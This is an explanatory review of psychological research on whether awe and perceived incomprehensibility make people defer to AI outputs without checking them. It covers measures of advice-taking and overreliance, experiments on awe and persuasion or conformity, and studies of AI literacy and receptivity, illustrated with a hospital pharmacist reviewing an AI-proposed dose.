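# How awe and perceived incomprehensibility affect human deference to powerful AI systems

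## What do awe, incomprehensibility and deference mean?

Deference to artificial intelligence means accepting an AI system's output because that system produced it. Psychologists and computer scientists study deference because AI now outperforms most people at many tasks, still makes mistakes, and often works in ways its users cannot follow. They ask, among other things, whether people check an AI's answers less than they should when they see it as vastly superior to themselves or beyond their understanding.

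Suppose a hospital pharmacist has to approve or reject the dose that an AI proposes for a patient with failing kidneys. Over the past year, the AI has been right more often than the hospital's pharmacists. Today its dose is about twice what the pharmacist would have chosen, and its reasoning is several pages of modelling that the pharmacist cannot follow. The pharmacist is an *overseer*, a person whose task is to review an AI's outputs and correct or reject them. *Checking* is any act that could reveal an error in an output, such as redoing a step of the calculation or opening a source. The pharmacist could do either of these, or approve the dose without checking it.

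### Awe and incomprehensibility

*Awe* is the emotion people feel before something vast that does not fit their present understanding. This definition follows *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (2003), in which the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed that all clear cases of awe share two appraisals, or ways of judging a situation. These are perceived vastness and a need for accommodation, which means that the person would have to revise their existing ideas to take the experience in. Both are necessary, so neither a huge car park, which is vast but easy to understand, nor a good card trick, which is baffling but does not seem vast, is a clear case of awe.

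Vastness can be abstract as well as physical. *Awe as a meaning making emotion* gives the example of the explanatory power of the theory of natural selection. An AI would presumably have to seem vast in a similarly abstract sense, since its users see only text on a screen. Keltner and Haidt also list five appraisals that vary from case to case and make awe more or less pleasant: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. Exceptional ability and threat are the most likely to apply to AI, so awe at an AI could be close to admiration or to dread. Keltner and Haidt based this scheme on a review of writing about awe in religion, philosophy, sociology and psychology, so it serves better as a definition than as a finding. Learning how awe affects a person's judgement requires experiments.

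*Perceived incomprehensibility* is a person's belief that they cannot follow how a source reached its output. It needs no emotion. Many people find tax law impossible to follow, for example, without feeling awe. It also differs from *opacity*, which means that a system's workings are hidden from its users or not understood by them, whatever the users believe. The belief can be wrong in either direction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, notes that an AI's explanation may oversimplify or misrepresent the decision behind it. Someone who reads such an explanation may feel they understand a system that remains opaque to them. Conversely, the pharmacist may give up on several pages of modelling that turn out to be a textbook formula in unfamiliar notation.

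### Four beliefs that are easy to run together

*Deference* means adopting an output because of who or what produced it, without judging its content oneself. For example, a pharmacist defers to an AI if she signs off on its dose because the AI is usually right, whether or not the dose is correct. If she recalculates the dose and gets the same figure before signing, she agrees with the AI without deferring to it.

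Somewhere between being impressed and signing, the pharmacist may pass through four beliefs:

1. The AI is impressive.
2. It is more accurate than I am on this question.
3. I cannot evaluate its answer.
4. I need not check it.

None of these entails the next, although in a busy pharmacy they could easily feel like a single thought.

An AI's impressive record is an average over many questions, but a pharmacist using it has to decide about one patient. Suppose a nurse typed the patient's weight in pounds into a field meant for kilograms. The AI has calculated a dose for someone more than twice as heavy, and the pharmacist, who has met the patient, is the better judge of this dose. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) mentions a less dramatic laboratory example, an image-sorting task in which people did better than the AI on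 some images and worse on others.

An AI can be more accurate than people and still give answers they can evaluate, because testing an answer is often far easier than finding one. An AI may be better than any pharmacist at searching thousands of drug combinations for one without a harmful interaction, but a pharmacist can still look up the combination it proposes in a few minutes.

The step from "I cannot evaluate its answer" to "I need not check it" is the most dangerous and the least logical. If the pharmacist cannot evaluate the dose, an error in it will reach the patient unless something else catches it. That is a reason to look for a check that does not require following the AI's reasoning, such as comparing the dose with the maximum in a reference book or re-entering the patient's weight and running the calculation again. A check can be useful even when the AI outperforms the pharmacist.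 An AI that is right nine times in ten is more accurate than a pharmacist who is right eight times in ten, but it still gets one dose in ten wrong. The pharmacist may be justified in not checking, but that depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm it is likely to prevent, and the other three beliefs don't establish either.

Several established terms describe how a source's identity affects what people believe. *Authority bias* is believing a claim more strongly than its source's reliability warrants because the source has high status. Deferring to a reliable source need not involve any bias. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. *Algorithm aversion* is giving it less weight, often after seeing the algorithm err. *Automation bias* is following an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing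 other information. It doesn't require admiring the aid, since habit or a heavy workload could be enough.

*AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI works and is used, measured by a test rather than by people's ratings of their own familiarity with chatbots. *AI receptivity* is readiness to use AI or have it do a task. A highly receptive person might still check all of the AI's output, so studies of willingness to use AI do not measure whether people accept its output unchecked.

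### Measuring deference

Nobody can observe deference directly, because the definition turns partly on a person's reason for accepting something. Researchers observe what people do with advice and infer the rest. In the most common experiment on advice-taking, a participant gives a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is how far the participant moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the advice and the first estimate:

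weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 145, the participant has moved 45 of the 60 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 45/60 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

A weight of advice of 0.75 is high by ordinary standards. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either one alone, so moving about halfway would be sensible,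 but most people move less than that.

The measure has some awkward corners. The formula breaks down when the advice equals the first estimate, since it then divides by zero, and the result is hard to interpret when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excluded cases of both kinds, though they made up only a few per cent of its data. Averages are a bigger worry. As Love and colleagues explain, a participant who ignores the advice 70% of the time and swallows it whole the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, exactly like a participant who always moves three-tenths of the way. Only the former ever accepts an answer outright, which is the behaviour of most concern in an overseer. (In their own experiment, where 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours in a display, compromise between the two estimates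 was the commonest pattern.)

Many decisions, such as the pharmacist's choice to approve or reject, have no numerical scale. For these, researchers use the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the AI's. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that a measure of this kind needs no correct answer, so it works even when nobody knows the truth. But neither the switch fraction nor the weight of advice can distinguish a sensible change of mind from a foolish one. For example, moving from 100 to 145 makes an estimate more accurate if the true value is 160, but less accurate if it is 100.

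### Why agreement is a poor measure

*Overreliance* is accepting outputs that are wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting outputs that are right. Neither can be measured by how often a person agrees with an AI. Suppose two reviewers see the same 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. Reviewer A accepts all 80 right outputs and 16 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 78 right outputs and 4 wrong ones.

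| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 96 of 100 (96%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Overreliance rate (wrong outputs accepted) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Underreliance rate (right outputs rejected) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Correct verdicts | 84 of 100 (84%) | 94 of 100 (94%) |

The agreement figures differ by 14 points, but A lets through four times as many errors as B. A perfect reviewer would agree with this AI exactly 80% of the time, so any rate above 80% means some errors got through. B's 82% doesn't prove that B reviewed carefully, because someone who accepted 82 outputs at random would have the same agreement rate and would let through 16.4 of the 20 errors on average.

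The problem gets worse as the AI gets more accurate. If one output in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time and a perfect reviewer agrees 99% of the time, a difference too small to detect reliably in a real workplace. To find out whether people catch errors, researchers have to include enough errors and count those cases separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, records overall adherence to the AI's advice but scores harmful adherence only on trials where the AI was wrong.

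Even "overreliance" has different meanings across studies. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that use only the final decision and count anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer as over-relying. Ten others also use the person's first answer, and count only cases where it differed from the AI's. This matters for deference because if the pharmacist would have picked the same wrong dose unaided, the AI's authority did not cause the mistake, and researchers can tell only if they collect first answers.

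Twenty of the 22 studies collect participants' own answers before showing them the AI's, in at least some of their experiments. This is good practice, but deference at work could well be higher than in these experiments, because someone who must commit to an answer first has already done some of the thinking that a hurried overseer would skip. Twenty studies also relied on novices, who often had no expertise in what they were judging and little at stake.

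### Trust, reliance and checking

*Trust* is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is the behaviour of using the system's output in a decision. Checking the output is also a behaviour, but it must be measured separately because a person can check and then accept, or reject without checking. Raees and Papangelis argue that self-reported trust is a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or may trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them.

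In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. They rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but still followed its advice on the fifth and final question 61% of the time. That question was the one each student had felt least sure about, which probably explains much of the result, since people can doubt an adviser and still doubt their own guess more. The 61% measures reliance rather than overreliance, because the chatbot sometimes argued for the right answer on the final question.

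Trust and reliance are related, though. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more willingness to depend on the AI agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.425). That accounts for about 18% of the variation in agreement, which is enough to matter but far too little for a questionnaire to replace observing what people do.

Checking is harder to study, and people describe it vaguely. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they double-check AI answers to a moderate degree, and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume such answers are accurate until proven otherwise. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and logged every web page they opened. Half of the answers were wrong. Of the participants,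 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources, but they completed the trust questionnaire after the task, which may have partly influenced their ratings. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people consulted outside sources.

Consulting other sources did not reliably help either. The number of ordinary web pages a participant opened did not predict accuracy, but consulting other AI sources did. The study's design may have contributed to this, since Yazan and colleagues took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a quick search could have confirmed the mistake. But the pharmacist faces the same hazard if the reference book and the AI share an error. An act counts as checking because it could reveal an error, even if it doesn't.

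A user's satisfaction with an AI system's answer does not show that the user checked it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a study in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems while their use of the sources provided was tracked. Hover and click rates for the sources stayed below 25% for every system, while satisfaction ratings mostly exceeded 4 out of 5. The sample was very small, and mouse movements don't show whether a student checked an answer from memory.

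## What does awe do to judgement?

Most experiments on awe and judgement evoke awe with landscapes, videos or memories, and then give people an unrelated task. They therefore study *incidental* awe, whose cause has nothing to do with the judgement. In some experiments awe made people harder to persuade with bad arguments, but in others it made them more likely to go along with a majority.

### Awe and weak arguments

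The main evidence that awe makes people more careful comes from *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing* (Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld, 2010). Earlier research had found that people in a good mood tend towards *heuristic processing*, which means relying on shortcuts such as an author's expertise or the number of arguments, rather than *systematic processing*, which means weighing the arguments themselves. Griskevicius and colleagues suspected that this effect differs between good moods, and that awe would encourage systematic processing.

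In the first experiment, 398 students spent up to 12 minutes writing about a personal experience. The awe group recalled seeing a panoramic view for the first time, and a control group recalled doing the laundry. Five other groups wrote about experiences that evoke other positive emotions, including amusement and enthusiasm about a coming event. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, everyone read nine arguments for making students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students read strong arguments, for example that starting salaries had risen by over $6,000 at a university with such exams and by only $850 at comparable universities without them. Others read weak arguments, such as a survey that a professor's son had done among his friends.

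The strong arguments worked about equally well whatever emotion students felt. The weak arguments persuaded amused students more than the control group, and there were signs of the same effect for enthusiasm (p = 0.055, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the emotion had no effect). The weak arguments persuaded awed students less than the control group (p = 0.034). Awe therefore widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, rather than making students harder to persuade in general. Among amused students, that gap almost disappeared.

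In the second experiment, a new group of 337 students each read a short story and imagined being its main character. In the awe story, the character ended up at the top of the Eiffel Tower, looking out over Paris. The students then read an essay arguing that marking should be harsher, with an average grade of C. Its arguments were deliberately weak (one was that students would feel better about themselves), but it was attributed to a distinguished Harvard professor and looked like an article from a respected publication. Awed students were again less persuaded than the control group (p = 0.036), and enthusiastic students were more persuaded (p = 0.042). The result for amusement was in the same direction as before but weaker (p = 0.086).

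This experiment comes close to testing deference, because a student who relied on the professor's status would have accepted the essay. But every student saw the professor's name. Without a group that read the same essay under an unknown author's name, we can't tell whether awed students gave less weight to status or were more put off by the arguments.

Griskevicius and colleagues propose that awe evolved to help people form new ideas in unfamiliar, information-rich surroundings. On this view, awe turns attention from everyday concerns to whatever is new, and a reader who pays close attention is more likely to notice a bad argument. Their data only partly support this explanation. Awed students listed more thoughts about the essay than the control group (7.2 on average against 5.1), but the number of thoughts did not predict how persuaded a student was. Of the two extra thoughts, about one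 favoured the proposal, only 0.3 opposed it and the rest were irrelevant. Awed students also rated the situation in their story as slightly less certain, but a formal test did not confirm that this explained the effect (p = 0.215).

The effect is also modest. In the first experiment, the contrast between awe and the control group accounted for about 1% of the variation in attitudes, and both p-values for awe are only slightly below the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect appeared twice, with different methods, which makes it more credible, but a large replication by another team would be much stronger evidence.

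### Awe and conformity

Prade and Saroglou (2023), in *Awe and social conformity*, predicted something close to the opposite. They reasoned that awe strengthens people's sense of belonging to a group and makes them feel less important, so awed people should be more willing to follow others. They tested this in two online experiments with 593 people in total. In the first, people made to feel awe valued respect for social norms more than people made to feel amusement or left in a neutral state. In the second, awe made people more likely to adopt the majority's opinion.

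SuchScience's summary *New Study Shows That Awe Can Encourage Social Conformity* describes an experiment with students at French-language universities in Belgium, about 80% of them women. The students watched short videos, and those in the awe group saw waterfalls, deserts and high mountains. They then judged how much contrast an abstract image should have. About 52% of the awed students chose the majority's preferred option, compared with 37% of the amused students and 32% of those in a neutral state.

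A gap of 20 percentage points is large, but how much contrast an abstract image should have is a matter of taste. Nobody made a mistake by following the majority, and people without strong opinions lost nothing by it. This is very different from a pharmacist approving a dose she privately doubts. Shopping experiments have a similar limitation. *Awe, consumer conformity and social connectedness* reports a survey and two laboratory experiments in which awe increased people's preference for options that a majority endorsed, and a feeling of connection to others accounted for the effect.

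Some results conflict with these findings. *Basic human values and the transformative effects of awe*, a 2025 conference abstract covering four experiments with 1,440 people, reports that awe brought conformity values to mind less than control experiences did. This is only a partial contradiction, because people don't always act on the values that come to mind. In *Influence of Positive and Threatened Awe on the Attitude Toward Norm Violations*, a sample of only 24 people rated serious breaches of social norms as very slightly less inappropriate after pleasant awe than before it (4.83 against 4.95).

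### The small self

The argument that awe leads to conformity depends partly on the *small self*, a sense that oneself and one's concerns matter less beside something vaster. *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (Piff, Dietze and colleagues, 2015) reports five studies of it with 2,078 people. In one, 254 students watched five minutes of sweeping nature footage, comic animal clips or a man describing the construction of a kitchen countertop. They then rated statements such as "I feel small or insignificant" on a seven-point scale. The awe group averaged 4.7, the amused group 3.7 and the neutral group 3.0. Each student could also share ten raffle points with a stranger. The awe group gave away 5.2 on average, and the other groups gave 4.5 and 4.3.

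In another of the studies, 90 students spent one minute looking up either at eucalyptus trees more than 200 feet tall or at a nearby building. An experimenter then spilled a box of 11 pens. Students who had looked at the trees picked up slightly more pens, 7.7 on average compared with 7.0. They also felt less entitled. When asked how much they should receive for taking part, they named $3.57 on average, compared with $5.74 in the other group.

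Someone who feels small might also trust their own judgement less, which would matter for deference. Piff and colleagues did not measure confidence in answers, and people can ask for less money without doubting their own answers. More recent work suggests that awe can make people feel small without making them doubt themselves. In *Small but still significant*, Edwards, Mendenhall and colleagues measured people before and after awe in four experiments. In the first, 228 students watched either the Northern Lights or a reel of news bloopers. Awe made the students feel smaller, but their sense that they mattered rose in both groups. Edwards and colleagues also report that awe did not change people's self-esteem or how certain they were about themselves.

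Work by Edwards and colleagues also raises doubts about how researchers measure the small self. Bai and colleagues (2017) asked people to draw themselves and found that awed people drew smaller figures. Edwards and colleagues point out that the sheet of paper stayed the same size, so people could only show that the world felt bigger by drawing themselves smaller. In Edwards and colleagues' second experiment, with 603 people, those who wrote about an awe experience felt no smaller afterwards than before. The two groups differed because the control group felt larger.

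Humility would be a more direct route from awe to deference, but the evidence for it is shaky. *Awe and humility* (Stellar, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) linked awe to humility, but the one recorded replication, published in a student journal in 2024, failed. In it, awed and neutral participants disclosed much the same ratio of strengths to weaknesses. A single student replication does not refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that finding.

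The effect on generosity and helping has better support. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined 459 experimental results in *The relationship between awe and prosocial behavior*. Awe groups scored higher on prosocial behaviour than comparison groups, by an average of 0.75 standard deviations in collectivist cultures and 0.28 in individualist ones. The difference was 0.60 when people described their own behaviour or intentions, but 0.34 when researchers observed real acts such as picking up pens. Unpublished studies found effects at least as large as published ones, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the result.

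However, feeling small seems to explain only a small part of the link between awe and prosocial behaviour. Lin and colleagues estimated from correlations between the measures that self-diminishment alone accounted for about 18% of the link. Self-diminishment and self-transcendence (the feeling of being part of something larger) together accounted for less than half. The researchers' search terms for prosocial behaviour included trust and compliance, but none of their four categories of behaviour isolates either one, so the analysis can't show whether awed people are more compliant.

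### Threat, uncertainty and hidden agents

Awe can be unpleasant. Gordon, Stellar and colleagues (2017), in *The dark side of the sublime*, studied a threat-based form that people feel when faced with vast, complex and dangerous things such as tornadoes. Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang (2022), in *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe*, argue that it is better understood as a mixed emotion than as a negative form of awe. In ratings collected by Piff and colleagues, a video of tornadoes and volcanoes produced about as much awe as a slow-motion video of coloured droplets hitting milk (5.6 and 5.4 out of 7). But the tornado and volcano video produced more fear (an average of 3.4, compared with 1.4) and less happiness (2.3, compared with 5.2).

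Both videos nevertheless made people feel smaller and choose more equal divisions of points with a stranger. This fits a meta-analysis of 84 studies and 17,801 participants by Pérez, Lench and colleagues (2022), which found that awe affected experience, judgement and behaviour, with similar effects in pleasant and threatening contexts. Because the meta-analysis pooled many kinds of outcome, it is better evidence that awe has distinctive effects than that awe makes people more or less critical. It does suggest that awe mixed with dread can affect people much as pleasant awe does.

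Awe may affect judgement more through uncertainty than through fear. *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (Valdesolo and Graham, 2014) reports five studies in which awe increased belief in the supernatural and made people more likely to see intention in random events. They attributed both effects to a lower tolerance for uncertainty. Their results don't depend on the popular theory that people believe in gods because the human mind is overly quick to detect agents. *Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025) argues that this theory has attracted strong criticism and no supportive evidence.

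A pharmacist who is unsure about a dose and has a lower tolerance for uncertainty might recalculate it, or she might accept the first confident answer. The evidence on whether awe makes people want definite answers is mixed. Griskevicius and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who often feel awe had less need for a definite answer. But that finding concerns a personality difference, and a passing experience of awe may have a different effect.

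### Can both sets of findings be right?

One possible explanation for both findings is that awe makes people read arguments more closely but also makes them less confident in their own views. Griskevicius and colleagues gave students arguments to read, and a close reading would have exposed the weak ones. Prade and Saroglou asked participants for a judgement of taste, and those who doubted their own could rely on the majority's preference. If so, an awed pharmacist would judge an AI system's recommended dose well when it comes with reasons she can evaluate, but badly when it doesn't.

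Little evidence supports the half of this account that concerns confidence. Griskevicius and colleagues measured how certain the situation in a story seemed, not how sure students were of their own opinions, and they found only a marginal difference. Edwards and colleagues reported null results for self-esteem and self-certainty, which count against the account, though a person can be sure of who they are and still doubt their answer about a dose.

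Another possibility is that awe draws people towards their group rather than towards authority. Feelings of connection accounted for the conformity in the consumer experiments, and *Experiencing awe can deepen our psychological connection to social groups* (Dolan, 2025) describes further experiments in which awe led people to feel merged with their university or country. A Harvard professor who wants to lower students' grades is unlikely to seem part of the group. This explanation fits both sets of results without assuming any loss of confidence. It also implies that awe would do little to increase deference to a lone adviser, human or machine, unless people thought its advice reflected what everyone else thinks.

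Another possible explanation is that one of the findings is wrong. The evidence for resistance to weak arguments comes from one team, and the effect is small. The conformity result for judgements comes from a single online experiment. We won't know whether the findings really conflict until someone gives the same people both tasks and measures their confidence before they see any argument or majority opinion.

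### Awe at the source of advice

Even a firm answer about incidental awe would not settle the main question of how awe of an adviser affects deference to its advice. The studies paired the Eiffel Tower with an essay on grading and waterfalls with abstract images, so the source of awe was unrelated to what people judged. When the adviser itself inspires awe, the emotion could work differently, because the feeling and the advice would both favour the same judgement.

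There are two theoretical reasons to expect more deference in that case. Keltner and Haidt suggested that awe evolved because it encouraged reverence and devotion towards powerful leaders, according to a 2018 review for the John Templeton Foundation. Other psychologists think it evolved to help people find safe shelter, so this history is speculative. A more practical reason comes from Piff and colleagues, who suggest that awe may leave self-worth intact because its object is usually something people don't compare themselves with, such as a canyon, rather than another person. People do compare themselves with an adviser that does their job better than they can, so it might make them feel inferior in a way that landscapes don't.

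The only data on this are indirect. Lin and colleagues found that awe had a larger effect on prosocial behaviour when its trigger was social (0.84 standard deviations) than when it was physical (0.62) or cognitive (0.48), but the differences were not statistically reliable. The conference abstract on human values reports two experiments with 477 people, in which awe at other people brought somewhat different values to mind than awe at nature did.

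Awe at an adviser is also harder to study than awe at a video of a waterfall, because the feats that make an adviser awe-inspiring are usually evidence that it is good at its job. People who defer to it may be responding to that evidence and not to awe. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same information about the adviser's accuracy, vary only how awe-inspiring it seems, and count how many of its mistakes people catch.

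## Does awe at AI make people readier to rely on it?

Studies of awe at AI itself mostly measure whether people want to use AI, and rarely what they do with its answers. The most detailed evidence comes from seven studies by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, and that awe helps to explain why. Most of the people they asked expected the opposite. All 36 executives at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at customers who know more about AI, and about two-thirds of 301 online respondents predicted that knowledgeable people would want to use AI more.

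### Measuring literacy, magic and awe

Tully and colleagues wrote two multiple-choice tests of AI literacy. For the first, they started with 47 questions and dropped those that data scientists, programmers or ChatGPT flagged as irrelevant or ambiguous, which left 25. One question asks what training data is for, and another asks whether a text message to a friend is the result of an algorithm. Someone who guessed every answer would average about 7.5. For the second, Claude and ChatGPT each wrote a question on each of 17 skills that earlier researchers had identified as the core of AI literacy, and the team kept the better of each pair.

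One of the 17 questions asks where AI typically excels. The correct answer is pattern recognition, and the wrong answers include creativity and moral reasoning. Someone impressed by AI-written stories could lose a mark for that opinion, and would presumably also be more willing than most to let an AI write a story. The test would then partly measure the attitude it is supposed to predict. Tully and colleagues addressed this reasonably well by analysing the technical questions separately from those about AI's limits and ethics. People who scored lower on the technical questions alone still tended to be more receptive to AI.

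To measure whether AI seems magical, participants were asked how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and with the idea that AI seems to conjure answers out of thin air. Awe was measured with four statements from a study of telemedicine apps. Participants thought about the AI that powers products and services, then rated whether they felt awe, whether they were witnessing something grand, whether they perceived vastness and felt their jaw drop, and whether they had goosebumps and gasped.

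These four statements cover vastness well but leave out the other half of Keltner and Haidt's definition, the need to revise one's ideas. The statements about magic come closer to that half. They also come close to perceived incomprehensibility, since a person can't trace the origin of an answer that seems to arrive out of thin air. In a factor analysis, which tests whether answers to different questions vary together, magic and awe were related but distinct.

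### Lower literacy, higher receptivity

The main results are below. The last column gives the change in receptivity for each extra correct answer on the literacy test, so a negative number means that people who scored lower were more receptive.

| Study | Participants | Literacy test | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 students | 25 questions | Using a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
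| 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25 questions | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | Agreeing with four general statements about AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 7 | Half of 1,006 panel members | 17 questions | Preferring AI to a person for tasks thought to need human traits (1–7) | −0.12 |
| 7 | The other half | 17 questions | Preferring AI to a person for tasks not thought to need them (1–7) | +0.08 |

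The effects vary a good deal in size. In Study 4, the tasks included inventing a recipe and coming up with a funny story. People one standard deviation below the average literacy score were about 0.9 points more favourable to AI than those one standard deviation above it, a substantial gap on a seven-point scale. In Study 5, the equivalent gap was less than 0.2 points, and literacy accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in receptivity.

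Study 4 was also the first to measure whether AI seemed magical. People with lower scores found it more magical, and this accounted for somewhere between a tenth and a third of the link between lower scores and greater receptivity. Most of the link must therefore have other causes, or reflect aspects of people's reaction that the questions about magic missed.

### Awe and capability come apart

Study 5 matters most here because it measured awe. Tully and colleagues tested a *serial mediation*, a chain in which one variable affects a second, the second affects a third and the third affects the outcome. They proposed that lower literacy makes AI seem more magical, that this produces awe, and that awe makes people more receptive. The strength of such a chain is the product of its links. Suppose that each correct answer lowers the magic rating by 0.13 points, that each point of magic adds 0.7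 points of awe, and that each point of awe adds 0.4 points of receptivity. The effect through the whole chain is then −0.13 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about −0.036 per correct answer. (The first figure is from the study, and the other two are invented for illustration.)

The estimated effect of literacy on receptivity through magic and awe had a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to −0.02, which excludes zero. This effect was about as large as literacy's total effect on receptivity, so magic and awe could in theory account for nearly all of the total effect, which was very small.

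People who knew less about AI felt more awe and were more receptive to it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. Each extra correct answer went with a capability rating 0.07 points higher, and with 0.09 points less fear that AI would, for example, turn against humans or make them obsolete. These results count against two explanations that Tully and colleagues wanted to rule out, that people with lower literacy were more receptive because they thought AI more capable or because they feared it less. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for capability and fear, the link between low literacy and receptivity got stronger, which suggests that both beliefs had been making these people less receptive.

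Being impressed by an AI is therefore separate from believing it is better than oneself, as the pharmacist's four beliefs suggested. An awed pharmacist might welcome the AI's help but have a rather low opinion of its abilities. The combination of awe and fear also looks more like the threat-based awe people feel at tornadoes than like simple admiration.

This finding has limits. The capability questions asked whether an AI could do seven things, including composing a song and piloting a plane, but not whether it would do them better than a person. A smaller follow-up with 203 people and 26 tasks found no reliable link between literacy and perceived capability. The finding also compares people with different levels of AI literacy. Among people who know equally much about AI, those who feel the most awe may well also think it the most capable. Tully and colleagues submitted the paper in May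 2024. AI has since become much better at many tasks, and people who knew little about it then may have raised their estimates of what it can do.

### The reversal

Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical when it does something that people think requires a human trait, such as a sense of humour. Someone who knows how AI works can see how it might judge a joke by matching patterns, but someone who doesn't may be astonished to think that it finds the joke funny. AI shouldn't seem magical when it does a task that people don't think requires human traits.

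They tested this in Study 7 with ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same field. Half the participants rated tasks that seem to need human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial or counselling dying patients. The other half rated tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources or analysing medical test results. As the table shows, people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI for editorials and counselling, but less receptive to it for source-checking and test results.

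This complicates the worry about overseers. Calculating a dose for a patient with failing kidneys is much more like analysing test results than counselling the dying. If the pattern carries over to pharmacies, the pharmacists who know least about AI would be the least keen to have it calculate doses. A hospital chaplain asking a chatbot how to comfort a family would be closer to the cases where people who knew less about AI were more enthusiastic about it.

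The reversal could have an explanation other than magic, and Study 7 did not measure whether people saw AI as magical or felt awe at it. The coefficients imply that among people one standard deviation above average AI literacy, those rating the "human" tasks were about 1.7 points less favourable to AI than those rating the other tasks. Among people one standard deviation below average, the difference was about 0.6 points. People who know more about AI may distinguish more sharply between what it does well and what it does badly, which could explain the reversal without awe.

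Careless answering is another possible explanation. People who click at random get low literacy scores, and their ratings average out near the middle of each scale. They will therefore look unusually keen on AI for tasks where attentive people prefer humans, as may be true of creative work, and reluctant to use it where attentive people favour AI. Random answers could also raise low ratings of magic and lower high ratings of capability. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed an attention check, and failure was related to literacy scores. Tully and colleagues report that excluding those students did not change the significance of the result, and in Studies 4 and 5 they turned away anyone who failed a simple subtraction question at the start. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but people who passed that question could still have skimmed the rest of the survey.

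### From receptivity to unchecked acceptance

Receptivity to AI is different from deference to it, and Study 5's measure of receptivity is especially weak evidence of deference. Participants rated whether AI products would profoundly change their daily lives, made life easier, and had more benefits than drawbacks, and whether companies using AI were as trustworthy as others. None of these items measures what people do with an AI's answers. People could also agree with the first item without having a good opinion of AI, as a translator who expects to lose her job might.

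Study 2 came closest to asking about checking. Students saw a short report by ChatGPT and then considered four assignments: an opinion piece on vegetarianism, a report on how the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War, a love poem set in Venice and a story about adolescence. For each one, they chose among five options:

1. Not use the AI.
2. Use it for ideas, but write the assignment themselves.
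3. Have it write a first draft, then rewrite the draft.
4. Have it complete the assignment, then fact-check the text and fix any errors.
5. Have it complete the assignment, and submit the text as written.

The choice between options 4 and 5 is a rather good measure of intended checking, but the analysis doesn't isolate it. Tully and colleagues averaged each student's choices across the four assignments, so moving from no AI to asking it for ideas raised the average as much as moving from fact-checking the text to submitting it as written. Some of the effect certainly comes from the bottom of the scale, because students with lower literacy were more likely to say they would use AI at all. Isolating the effect on checking would require looking only at students who chose option 4 or 5 and testing whether those with lower literacy chose option 5 more often.

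The answer would still need careful interpretation. Study 2 did not measure awe, and a student who would hand in an unread report may be indifferent to the grade rather than in awe. The choices were also hypothetical, and the report on Franz Ferdinand is the only one of the four assignments where option 5 is clearly risky. A love poem, for example, contains few facts to check.

A more basic problem is that Tully and colleagues measured literacy and awe without experimentally varying either, a limitation they acknowledge for literacy. The statistical chain from literacy to awe to receptivity is therefore compatible with other causal orders. For example, people who already enjoy using AI may come to find it marvellous. The team also compared 27 countries and found more favourable attitudes to AI in those with less AI expertise. This fits their account, but countries differ in too many ways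 for the comparison to establish the direction of cause.

### Feeling small before God

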